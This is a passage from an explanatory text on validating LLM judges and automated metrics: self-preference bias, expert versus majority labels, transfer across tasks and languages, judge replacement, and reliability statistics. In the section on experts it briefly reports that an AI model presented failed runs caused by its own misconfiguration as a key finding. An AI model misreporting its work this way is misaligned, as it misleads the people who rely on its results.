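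*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews this and other explanations. A model may prefer its own text because that text is familiar to it, or it may rate a certain style highly and therefore write in that style. The paper cites studies in which models still favoured their own text and that of models in the same family after researchers accounted for quality. Either explanation is a problem for a team comparing systems, because a system related to the judge gets points that people wouldn't give it.

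Evidence on the size of self-preference is mixed. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges only slightly preferred stories from their own model family. A judge's trained character also changed the scores it gave to identical stories, so judges in one family may differ for reasons unrelated to which model wrote the text.

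A clearer test would have a model compare its own output with human work known to be better. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. If one of these models rated its own output above work that did meet the standard, the quality of its output couldn't explain the rating. The model might still favour AI-written work in general rather than its own, or miss what made the human work better. Having it compare other models' output with the same human work would help to separate these explanations.

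The practical remedy is to use a judge from a different model family than the systems being tested, or several judges from different families. Human ratings are still needed, because judges from different companies can be biased towards the same style.

### Majority preference, experts and correct answers

So far this comparison has treated human judgements as the standard, but a majority of raters can be wrong. Raters who haven't read the article may give full marks to the summary "The committee accepted the proposal" because it is clear, even though the committee rejected it. An automated judge that agrees with them perfectly will repeat their mistakes, and adding similar raters will only make the team more confident in the wrong scores.

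Majority labels also hide how divided people were, which is one of Calderon and colleagues' criticisms of the usual measures. A vote of two to one produces the same label as a unanimous vote. If 60% of readers prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, a judge that always picks A matches the majority every time but agrees with only 60% of readers. Treating B as an error would be a mistake if readers want different things.

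The objection is more serious for some qualities than for others. If the team wants summaries that its readers find clear, those readers' opinions come close to defining success. Their opinions are much weaker evidence of whether a summary is accurate or whether a legal argument would hold up in court.

Experts can catch errors that other readers would miss. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an earlier round of the same project, graders used the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on output length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who runs such experiments would check the settings first, but a casual reader could mistake the failures for an interesting result.

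The same round shows why the passing standard matters as much as the grader. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average, but Hong and colleagues say that the work on every one of those tasks would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. Even if an automated judge reproduced the 65% exactly, it would be wrong to read that figure as the share of usable work.

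The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects against an absolute standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's work on the same project, and count a success only if the AI's is at least as good. Comparing two AI systems with each other would show which was better, but not whether a client would accept the work of either. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects.

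Some tasks have answers that can be checked without human votes, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation is correct. These labels have very little random error, so almost all the noise that lowers the correlation comes from the metric. Using them can also change which judge ranks highest. This may partly explain why Llama 3.3 70B ranked so much lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench in *Reliability without Validity*, although JudgeBench is also harder.

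Correctness is only part of quality. A program can pass its tests and still be impossible to maintain, and a faulty argument can lead to a correct final number. Experts can judge maintainability and reasoning, but they are expensive and also disagree with each other, so the team has to measure their reliability as it would for any other rater.

For its 100 summaries, the team could ask three ordinary readers to rate clarity and two subject experts to check every claim against the article. Suppose the judge's clarity scores correlate at 0.6 with the readers' average. Suppose also that the experts find false claims in 20 summaries, and the judge flags five of those and no others. The judge then agrees with the experts on 85% of the summaries, but its kappa is only 0.35 and it misses three-quarters of the summaries with false claims. The team could reasonably keep using the judge to compare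 clarity, but would need another way to check accuracy.

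## Testing whether a result holds for other tasks, systems and judges

Suppose the team's judge has a correlation of 0.6 with readers' ratings of 100 English news summaries. That result is only weak evidence that the judge will work on court rulings or in Icelandic, because a metric that works in one setting can fail in another. The team has to compare the judge's scores with people's ratings again in the new setting.

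### Changing one condition at a time

The results are easiest to interpret if each new batch differs from the original in one respect. Suppose people rate 100 texts in every batch:

| Batch | What changed | Reliability of the human ratings | Judge's correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| English news summaries | – | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| English summaries of court rulings | Domain | 0.68 | 0.57 |
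| English answers to questions about the news articles | Task | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Icelandic news summaries | Language | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| English news summaries from the four best systems | Quality range | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| The original summaries, scored by a newer judge | Judge | 0.70 | 0.48 |

The drop in correlation from 0.60 to 0.57 for court rulings could easily be chance. The drop to 0.35 for answers to questions is too large to be chance, and rater noise can't explain it because those human ratings are as reliable as the original ones. The Icelandic raters were much noisier, and correcting for their noise raises the correlation from 0.40 to 0.60. The same correction raises the original 0.60 to 0.72, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12. The four best systems write summaries of similar quality, which lowers any metric's correlation, but 0.36 is still the relevant figure for a team choosing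 among them.

Changing one condition at a time can miss failures that occur only when conditions are combined. A judge might handle English court rulings and Icelandic news but fail on Icelandic court rulings. If the team plans to use the judge on Icelandic court rulings, it should add a batch of them to the test.

### Tasks and kinds of answer

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) gathered 20 datasets with over 70,000 human-rated items into a benchmark called JUDGE-BENCH (unrelated to JudgeBench). They had 11 language models rate the same items, using the human raters' instructions where these were available. They used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement on categorical ratings and Spearman's correlation for graded ratings. The table shows results for three of the models on seven of the datasets.

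| Dataset | Statistic | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, ordinary examples (following instructions) | Kappa | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| LLMBar, adversarial examples | Kappa | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Medical safety | Kappa | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | Spearman | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| WMT 2020, English to German | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
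| WMT 2023, English to German | Spearman | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o was the best of the three judges on recipes and the worst on SummEval, so the ranking of judges depended on the dataset, as it did in *Reliability without Validity*. Results also varied within a single task, English-to-German translation, where GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings was 0.63 on the 2020 translations and 0.22 on the 2023 ones. The 2023 translations may have been closer to one another in quality, or their human ratings may have been noisier.

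The safety results partly reflect refusals. Some models declined to rate sensitive items or gave explanations instead of ratings, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each unusable reply with a random rating. If a judge rates 70% of the items with a kappa of 0.50 and random ratings fill in the rest, its overall kappa is about 0.35. Random ratings can pull kappa towards zero but not consistently below it. On DICES-990, another safety dataset, the six models with the most usable replies all had negative kappas, so their ratings may reflect a different standard of safety from the raters'. The human raters also agreed poorly with each other on that dataset.

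Bavaresco and colleagues also found that the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts, and more on human-written text than on machine-written text. Both comparisons are between different datasets, so the experts may simply have rated harder material.

In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024) compared short answers with long ones. They took 15 examples from each of 20 tasks, collected answers from several small models and had three people rate the correctness of each answer from 1 to 3. Their statistic, pairwise accuracy, is the share of answer pairs for which the metric and the people agree on which answer is better or agree that the two are tied. People rarely consider a difference of 0.01 in a metric's scores meaningful, so the researchers treated scores within a small margin as ties. The table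 shows the results for English.

| Metric | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a reference answer | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 without a reference answer | 0.68 | 0.50 |

ROUGE-L was almost as good as GPT-4 with a reference on short answers, and much better than GPT-4 without one, but it was the worst of the three on long answers. An article title, for example, can be good without sharing any words with the reference title.

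ROUGE-L's accuracy averaged 0.75 across all the tasks, about two-thirds of which had short answers. If only about one-third of the tasks had short answers, the average would have been about 0.63 with the same metric.

The figures for long answers are worse than they look. On the average task, people judged about 56% of pairs to be ties, so a metric that gave every answer the same score would have had an accuracy of about 0.56. If ties were as common among the long answers, even GPT-4 with a reference was hardly better than such a metric.

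ROUGE-L also failed on some short answers. In one task the possible answers included "B entails A" and "B contradicts A", which share two of their three words, so a model that always gave one when the other was correct would still average about 0.67.

### Languages, references and thresholds

Doostmohammadi and colleagues repeated the test in Swedish with machine translations of the same examples. Pairwise accuracy fell by 0.074 for ROUGE-L and by 0.044 for GPT-4 without references, while GPT-4 with references did about as well as in English. ROUGE-L's formula is the same for any language, but its accuracy fell partly because the models' answers changed. In Swedish, the models sometimes answered with a synonym of the expected label, such as "sannolikt" (probable) for "troligt" (likely), which earned no credit under ROUGE-L.

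In *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering* (2026), Junqueira and Moreira tested metrics on Portuguese answers to 50 questions about the ocean and climate. They told four models to answer in one short sentence, but one of them, Sabiá-3, tended to write more. Word-overlap metrics penalized the extra length, while people preferred the fuller answers. The metrics therefore failed for a team that wants informative answers. But the raters scored correctness, completeness, relevance and clarity, and none of these criteria rewards brevity, so a team that needs answers to fit on a small screen might prefer the metrics' scores.

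WMT, the annual translation conference, tests metrics on a larger range of languages. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 metrics and judges with human ratings, most of them in all 16 language pairs. The quality of the references varied by language. For pairs such as English to Icelandic, raters placed the human reference above every system, but for English to Russian they ranked it around tenth of 19. Metrics that depend heavily on the reference did worse where it was poor. The correlation of chrF, which counts shared character sequences, was 0.15 lower in those language pairs, while several judges that don't use references did better there. Poor references would produce this pattern, but the pairs with good and poor references contain different languages, so reference quality may not be the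 only cause.

Lavie and colleagues also tested whether metrics could detect disastrous translations, which raters had scored below 10 out of 100. Some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic. A second human rater identified the disastrous Serbian translations with an F1 of 86%, compared with 73% for Claude 4 and 17% for chrF. One judge based on OpenAI's o3 model reached only 23%, although it was among the best at ranking whole systems. These figures overstate the metrics' performance, because the researchers chose each metric's threshold on the same data.

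Scores were much higher for Egyptian Arabic, where every metric reached an F1 of at least 76%. However, labelling every translation as disastrous, without examining any of them, would also give 76% if 61% of them are disastrous.

Before relying on a metric, a team can look for such failures by adding deliberately bad outputs to its test. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) built a test set of this kind, with empty translations and translations in the wrong language or a mixture of languages.

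A judge's score threshold may not transfer to new data even when its ranking does. Suppose a judge marks translations into Thai ten points lower than equally good translations into German. It can still rank the Thai translations correctly, but publishing only those that score above 85 will exclude many good ones. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, faced this problem when they built a judge to find error-free translations. They had to set its threshold on data from earlier years, although the new test had different languages and a different rating method. They therefore looked for a prompt and model whose accuracy changed little when the threshold moved, even if another combination had slightly higher peak accuracy.

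### One very poor system

A metric's correlation with human judgments also depends on which systems are tested. Outliers can greatly distort Pearson's correlation, and Lavie and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Mathur and colleagues on this problem.

| System | Human rating (0–100) | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83 | 33 |
| B | 81 | 31 |
| C | 79 | 34 |
| D | 77 | 32 |
| E | 30 | 12 |

The metric is useless for ranking the four good systems. It orders three of the six pairs as people do and three the opposite way, and its Pearson correlation with the human ratings is exactly 0. Adding system E raises the correlation to 0.99, because E is so far from the other four that it almost entirely determines the line through the five points. Kendall's tau also rises, from 0 to 0.40, because the metric and the human ratings both put E below the other four.

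The 0.99 correlation is evidence that the metric can recognize a terrible system, but it doesn't help someone choose between systems A and B. A team can check whether the correlation depends on a single system by removing each one in turn and recomputing it. They can also report the correlation for the best systems separately.

Systems can also distort a test if their developers trained them to score well on a metric. Some teams at WMT do this, so Lavie and colleagues repeated their analysis using only systems unlikely to have been tuned to metrics, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. They measured how closely each metric's comparisons of systems matched people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure for COMET-22, a common target for tuning, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while those for chrF and GPT-4.1 changed by less than 0.01. Removing systems could have changed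 the figure for every metric, so the stability of chrF and GPT-4.1 is good evidence that tuning caused much of COMET's problem.

The largest rise, from 0.572 to 0.684, was for a metric that scores the translation without using the source or the reference. Developers have little reason to tune a system to it. But it is a trained network of the same type as COMET, and it probably shares some of COMET's biases.

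### A WMT result that did not repeat

In the 2025 results, LLM judges were the best at ranking whole systems, but older metrics did better on individual segments, which were about a paragraph long. In 2026, the newest judges did best on both. The 2026 figures come from *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), which reproduces them from the official results.

| Metric | Segments, 2025 | Systems, 2025 | Segments, 2026 | Systems, 2026 |
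|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.554 | 0.789 | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| COMET-22 | 0.539 | 0.709 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| BERTScore | 0.553 | 0.770 | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| Claude 4 | 0.352 | 0.833 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.489 | 0.849 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | – | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | – | – | 0.736 | 0.924 |

Readers can compare metrics within a column but not across years, because the segment measure changed. The 2025 segment figures are the share of pairs of translations that a metric ordered as people did, counting ties, while the 2026 ones are correlations between differences in scores.

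Much else changed between the two tests. WMT (2026) added eleven language pairs and a new method of human rating. Professional translators wrote the 2025 references from scratch, but for 2026 the organizers planned to use corrected machine translations or synthetic references. Comparing the two tests therefore can't show why the result differed.

In the 2026 results, the judge based on Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, still did worse than chrF on the same segments and ratings on which GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash did well. (*Hy-MT3* concludes that all the LLM judges clearly beat the conventional metrics, but the Llama judge had a lower average than chrF and COMET-22.) Improvement in the judges is therefore probably part of the explanation, though the Llama judge may also have had a different prompt.

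### Replacing the judge

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) kept the answers the same and changed only the judge. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. They also used GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro for comparison. The table shows the share of verdicts that matched the human labels.

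| Dataset | Items | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 0.463 | 0.678 | GLM-5.1, 0.900 |
| PandaLM (pairs of general answers) | 894 | 0.779 | 0.769 | MiniMax-M2.7, 0.857 |
| Chatbot Arena (pairs of chatbot answers) | 1,997 | 0.625 | 0.688 | mimo-v2-pro, 0.742 |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers, three grades) | 200 | 0.595 | 0.530 | GLM-5.1, 0.680 |

A judge almost 20 times larger than another was much better on LLMBar but no better on PandaLM. Yang, Hou and Yang ran 18 tests comparing judges of neighbouring sizes and releases on the three datasets of paired answers. After they corrected for the number of tests, the only statistically significant differences were between the judges with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On LLMBar, the larger of these two judges had an accuracy of 0.617, compared with 0.463 for the smaller,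 so their verdicts differed on at least 15% of the pairs even though they judged the same answers.

No change in accuracy from one MiniMax release to the next was significant, even before the correction, and none exceeded 2.2 percentage points. The releases may still not be interchangeable. On LLMBar, 2.2 points is only about nine verdicts, so the test could easily miss a small gain. Equally accurate judges can also disagree often. Two judges that are each right on 80% of paired comparisons disagree on 40% of the comparisons if they make their mistakes on different items. A team that updates its judge should compare the old and new judges' verdicts item by item, as well as their accuracy.

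More accurate judges were also less biased by answer order. When the answers swapped places, Qwen3 1.7B changed 32.0% of its LLMBar verdicts, and the four MiniMax judges changed 11.7% to 14.7%. The newest of the four had the highest rate, so a later version isn't necessarily less biased. Across all eight judges, accuracy and this flip rate had a correlation of −0.96, though the very weak Qwen3 1.7B may account for some of that, as system E did above.

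Yang, Hou and Yang also tried taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts from one judge. Voting helps most if the errors are independent. With an accuracy of p, three independent votes have a correct majority with probability

$$P_3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

so a judge that is right 70% of the time would reach 78%. But the errors of a single judge had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 on LLMBar and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. To allow for this, the researchers let the chance of a correct verdict, q, vary between items according to a beta distribution with mean p:

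$$q \sim \text{Beta}(ps,\ (1-p)s), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

where ρ is the correlation between errors. If ρ is high, most items are either almost always right or almost always wrong, and more votes change little. With p = 0.70 and ρ = 0.70, three votes are right 70.4% of the time.

The model with correlated errors predicted the accuracy of the votes on LLMBar with a median error of 0.008, compared with 0.078 for the model with independent errors. The researchers estimated ρ from the same votes, which partly explains the close fit. Their example of Qwen3 1.7B, whose accuracy rose only from 0.463 to 0.482 with five votes, is weaker evidence because a judge no more accurate than a coin toss gains nothing from voting even if its errors are independent.

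Combining different judges also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. Having two judges debate produced much larger changes, but these are hard to interpret. When Qwen3 4B debated with GLM-5.1, the pair's final accuracy was 0.897, about the same as GLM-5.1 alone. The software also counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened.

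*Hy-MT3* shows how changing the judge can affect a ranking. Its main metric averages the scores of two judges, from DeepSeek and Qwen, and ranks DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first among the models that reason before they translate. A second metric uses an OpenAI model as the judge and ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first and the DeepSeek model fourth. Self-preference by the DeepSeek judge may have contributed to the difference, but the two metrics also use different prompts, and the top four models are within 0.6 points of each other on the second metric. However, both metrics rank Tencent's largest new model first among those that translate without reasoning.

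The paper's evidence for its main metric is incomplete. The test on the 2026 WMT data used Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge and no references, whereas most of the scores in the paper come from the other two judges with references. Those two judges were compared separately with ten human annotators, but only on translations between Chinese and English, while the models cover 102 languages.

### When the old judge is gone

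Bavaresco and colleagues warn that a company may retrain or retire its model at any time, which can make later comparisons invalid or impossible. A team can still compare systems if it saved their outputs, because a new judge can score them again. Suppose a judge scored systems A, B and C before its provider retired it, and the team now wants to compare all three with a new system, D. If the team kept the outputs of A and B but lost those of C, it can use a new judge to score A, B and D, but not the lost outputs of C.

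| System | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| B | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| C | 6.1 | – |
| D | – | 7.1 |

Scores from the same judge are still comparable with each other. Comparing D's 7.1 with A's old 7.4 would be a mistake, because the new judge gives A only 6.9. The team can't convert C's score by subtracting a constant either, since A lost 0.5 points and B lost 0.2. C was well below A under the old judge and D is slightly above A under the new one, so the team can reasonably infer that D is better than C, but not by how much.

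A team that expects to change judges should score the same outputs with the old and new judges while the old one is still available. These should include some weak outputs, since the two judges may differ most on those. A team that stores a copy of an open judge model can keep using it indefinitely, but may still want to switch to a better one.

### Agreement between metrics

If ROUGE and BERTScore make the same mistakes, a higher score for system A on both metrics is little more convincing than a higher score on one. Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), in *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, used 270,000 scores from nine datasets to measure how similarly metrics and people rank systems. On average, two automated metrics ranked 20% of pairs of systems in opposite orders, while a metric and a human rating did so for 35%.

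These averages allow a rough estimate of how much a second metric helps. Suppose two metrics are each right on 65% of pairs and agree on 80%. Then both are right on 55% of pairs and both are wrong on 25%. When they agree, they are right 55/80 of the time, or 69%, which is barely better than one metric alone. If their errors were independent, they would agree on only about 55% of pairs and be right on 78% of those.

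Colombo and colleagues also trained a program to predict human ratings from all the automated metrics together. The correlation between its predictions and the actual ratings rarely exceeded 0.4. Human ratings on one criterion, such as readability, predicted ratings on another much better than the metrics did. The researchers suggest that good systems tend to do well on every criterion. Raters who like a text may also give it high marks on every criterion.

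The study covers word-overlap metrics and learned metrics such as BERTScore. Most of these compare the output with the same reference, so a misleading reference can distort all their scores at once. The study predates the wide use of LLM judges, but Tiwari's two judges also agreed more with each other than with people, and the mixed groups of judges in Yang, Hou and Yang's study still shared errors. A second metric is more useful if it is likely to fail in different ways. For example, checking each claim against the article could confirm a high ROUGE score better than BERTScore can.

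### A limited metric or a false finding

When a result fails to replicate, the original finding may have been false, or it may have been true only under the original conditions. To find out which, a team can first recheck the result on the original data. BaryScore's lead over MoverScore disappeared when Chen and colleagues recomputed both metrics on the original data, so that finding was false from the start. If the result holds, the team can then test it on a new sample of the same kind. A failure there suggests that the original result came from chance or a peculiarity of the first sample.

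If the result holds on a fresh sample and fails only when the task, language or judge changes, the team has found a limit of the metric. For example, Doostmohammadi and colleagues confirmed earlier evidence that ROUGE-L tracks human ratings of short answers, but found that it doesn't for long ones. A team can still use it for short answers.

A replication is often too small to show whether the original result holds. Suppose a metric had a correlation of 0.60 with human judgments across 12 systems, and a replication with 10 other systems gives 0.45. The 95% intervals are roughly 0.04 to 0.87 and −0.25 to 0.84. Both include every value from 0.04 to 0.84, so the lower correlation is no reason to think the original result failed to replicate.

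It is still unclear whether the 2025 finding that chrF beats LLM judges on individual segments holds for newer judges. Lavie and colleagues published their data, so someone could run Gemini 3.6 Flash on the 2025 translations and compute the 2025 statistic. If the newer judge beats chrF there, the finding was true of the 2025 judges but is now out of date. If chrF still wins, the two years' results differ because of the languages, references, ratings or statistic, and researchers would have to change those one at a time to find the cause.

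## Calculating reliability and choosing the number of repeats

Once a team has settled on a judge, it has to decide how many texts to score and how many times to score each one. The answer depends on how much of the variation in the scores comes from real differences between the texts and how much is error. The reliability R from the correction for noise expresses this as a share of the variance:

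$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

"True" here means the stable part of a score, which includes any steady bias.

A judge's reliability, like that of human ratings, depends on how much the texts vary. If its scores have an error variance of 1, its reliability is 4/5, or 0.80, on summaries of widely varying quality (a true variance of 4), but 0.25/1.25, or 0.20, on summaries of similar quality (a true variance of 0.25). The coefficient therefore describes both the judge and the set of texts, and a team could raise it by adding some terrible summaries to the set. Reporting the error variance as well shows whether a higher coefficient comes from smaller errors or more varied texts.

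To estimate reliability, a team needs K scores for each text. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, give the standard formulas for a single score and for the average of K scores:

$$R_1 = \frac{MSB - MSW}{MSB + (K-1)\,MSW}, \qquad R_K = 1 - \frac{MSW}{MSB}$$

MSW is the average variance of repeated scores of one text, and MSB is K times the variance of the texts' means. In the earlier example of five summaries with five scores each, MSW was 2.0 and the means had a variance of 0.50, so MSB was 2.5. The reliability is 0.5/10.5, or about 0.05, for a single score and 0.20 for the average of five.

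The result also depends on what the team varies between repeats. Li and Ni measured how hard multiple-choice questions are for language models, using 16 versions of the prompt. Rerunning one version gave identical answers, so reliability calculated from reruns would have been perfect. When calculated across the 16 versions, the reliability of a single version was at most 0.65 for every model.

Correcting a correlation for noise means dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, so very low reliabilities can inflate the result. For example, an observed correlation of 0.20 with reliabilities of 0.02 and 0.30 would be corrected to 2.6. Li and Ni applied the correction to two measures of how hard images are for a neural network to classify. In 70 of 100 classes of images, the corrected correlation was larger than 1 because some estimated reliabilities were close to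 zero. Li and Ni recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then using their upper confidence limits in the calculation.

### A reliability of 0.52 for error-free labels

A team that runs its judge only once has no repeats to compare. If the judge fills in a checklist, the team may be tempted to treat the items on the list as repeated measurements of the same answer. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, does this for yes-or-no items:

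$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

Here K is the number of items, p_j is the share of answers that satisfy item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is high if answers that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested whether this figure measures the judge. Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten statements, and each answer contained a random selection of them, often with a similar-looking sentence in place of a missing one. Zhu therefore knew the correct verdict on every statement without asking human raters.

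Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which statements each answer contained, and its output was usable for 180 answers. It got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong, almost always by marking a missing statement as present. It made this error on 10.4% of the missing statements, and it marked 0.1% of the present statements as missing. In one answer about refrigerators, it gave credit for an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned.

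KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct labels. A perfect judge would also score 0.52, so KR-20 does not measure the judge's reliability here. Each statement appeared in roughly 55% of the answers, so the sum of p(1 − p) in the formula is about 2.48, and the totals from the correct labels had a variance of 4.67. The correct labels alone give (10/9) × (1 − 2.48/4.67), or 0.52.

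The near-perfect match was partly luck. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.073 to 0.074. If the judge's errors had fallen at random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470, but the errors clustered in certain answers and questions, which pushed the coefficient back up. Errors can therefore raise KR-20 as well as lower it, so it is a poor way to rank judges.

Zhu then simulated sets of answers that differed in how many statements they contained.

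| Share of statements in each answer | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on average in every answer | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Between 30% and 70% | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Between 20% and 80% | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Between 10% and 90% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

At the real judge's error rate, changing only which answers were graded moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge with a 20% error rate can even have a slightly higher KR-20 than one with a 10% error rate (0.46 against 0.45) if the answers it grades vary more.

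Two other statistics had a similar problem: they were lower for the correct labels than for the judge's labels. With a pass mark of five statements, the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were correct for 92.8% of the answers. Its dependability index, a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, was 0.60. Its Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which counts variation from the choice of checklist statements as error, was 0.81. The correct labels, which are 100% accurate by definition, had values of 0.54 and 0.78.

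Zhu recommends reporting how much the texts vary and computing every coefficient on correct labels too, and advises against comparing the dependability index with an accuracy. The most useful recommendation is to report how often the judge wrongly accepts and how often it wrongly rejects, because those rates describe the judge directly.

The study used only one judge, and its task of finding sentences that appear word for word is easier than most judging. Counting the 30 unusable outputs as errors would make the error rate 18.3%. These limits affect the judge's figures but not the central result, because the 0.52 for error-free labels doesn't involve a judge.

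### The 0.7 threshold

A more elaborate method comes from educational testing, where item response theory estimates a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, put the text in the student's place and used versions of the judge's prompt as the questions. They had four versions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. In their model, the probability that version p gives text j a rating of at least k is

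$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

where θ_j is the quality of the text as the judge sees it, β_pk is the quality at which a rating of k or more becomes as likely as not, and α_p is how sharply the prompt separates better texts from worse ones. Fitting the model gives each text an estimated quality and an uncertainty, and from these comes the marginal reliability:

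$$R = \frac{\text{variance of the estimated qualities}}{\text{variance of the estimated qualities} + \text{average squared uncertainty}}$$

Choi and colleagues accept values above 0.7 and write that a low value suggests a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". All seven judges they tested had values between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether a chatbot's reply was understandable.

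Zhu objects that this figure depends on how much the texts vary, just as KR-20 does. If nearly all the replies are understandable, even a good judge has little to detect. Fixing the spread of θ at about 1 for any set of texts, as the model does, doesn't answer the objection, because stretching a narrow range of quality to a standard width increases the judge's noise by the same factor.

The strongest evidence against the threshold comes from an experiment by Choi and colleagues themselves. GPT-4o's reliability in rating how natural the replies sounded was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale. If the model lacked the capability to judge naturalness, adding two points to the scale could not have supplied it. Their practical advice, to adjust the scale when reliability is low, is milder than the quotation.

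The yes-or-no scale may also have contributed to the low reliabilities for understandability. But the judges used the same scale to rate whether a reply used the facts supplied, and those ratings had reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.73. If nearly all the replies were understandable, that would explain the difference, although the study doesn't test this.

Zhu is right about the threshold, but comparisons between judges on the same texts and scale are still informative. In ratings of how helpful answers were, GPT-4o had a marginal reliability of 0.84 and GPT-4o-mini 0.67, and differences in the texts can't explain that gap. High reliability doesn't make a judge valid. The seven judges had reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96 when they rated images, but those ratings had almost no correlation with people's.

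### What averaging buys

If the errors are independent, averaging K scores of each text divides the error variance by K. Putting that into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$R_K = \frac{K R_1}{1 + (K-1) R_1}$$

With a single-score reliability of 0.5, four repeats give 2/2.5, or 0.80.

| Reliability of one score | 2 scores | 4 scores | 8 scores | 16 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
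| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

A team can also solve the formula for the number of scores it needs to reach a target reliability R*:

$$K = \frac{R^*(1-R_1)}{R_1(1-R^*)}$$

rounded up. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of creative drawing, does this with a target of 0.75. In an existing collection of drawings, one person's creativity rating had a reliability of 0.39, so five ratings per drawing would be enough. The collection has a median of eight, which gives 0.84.

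The five summaries with a single-score reliability of 0.05 would need 80 scores each to reach 0.80. That is a lot of work to rank summaries that hardly differ, and a team that only wants to compare two systems doesn't need to do it.

The formula assumes that the extra scores are interchangeable with the first. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to five judges from different model families and, because of this assumption, treats the result as an upper bound. The formula is for averages. For majority votes, a team can instead resample its own repeats, as Yagubyan did to arrive at 11 trials.

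### Errors that repeats share

Repeated scores often contain the same mistake. If each score of a text has an error variance of σ² and any two of the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right]$$

If the correlation between errors is ρ = 0.7, the average of five scores has 0.7 + 0.3/5 = 0.76, or 76%, of the variance of a single score. Averaging a hundred scores would still leave just over 70%. If the errors were independent, averaging five scores would leave 20%.

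This floor comes from systematic error, such as a judge adding a point for a summary's bullet points every time it scores that summary.

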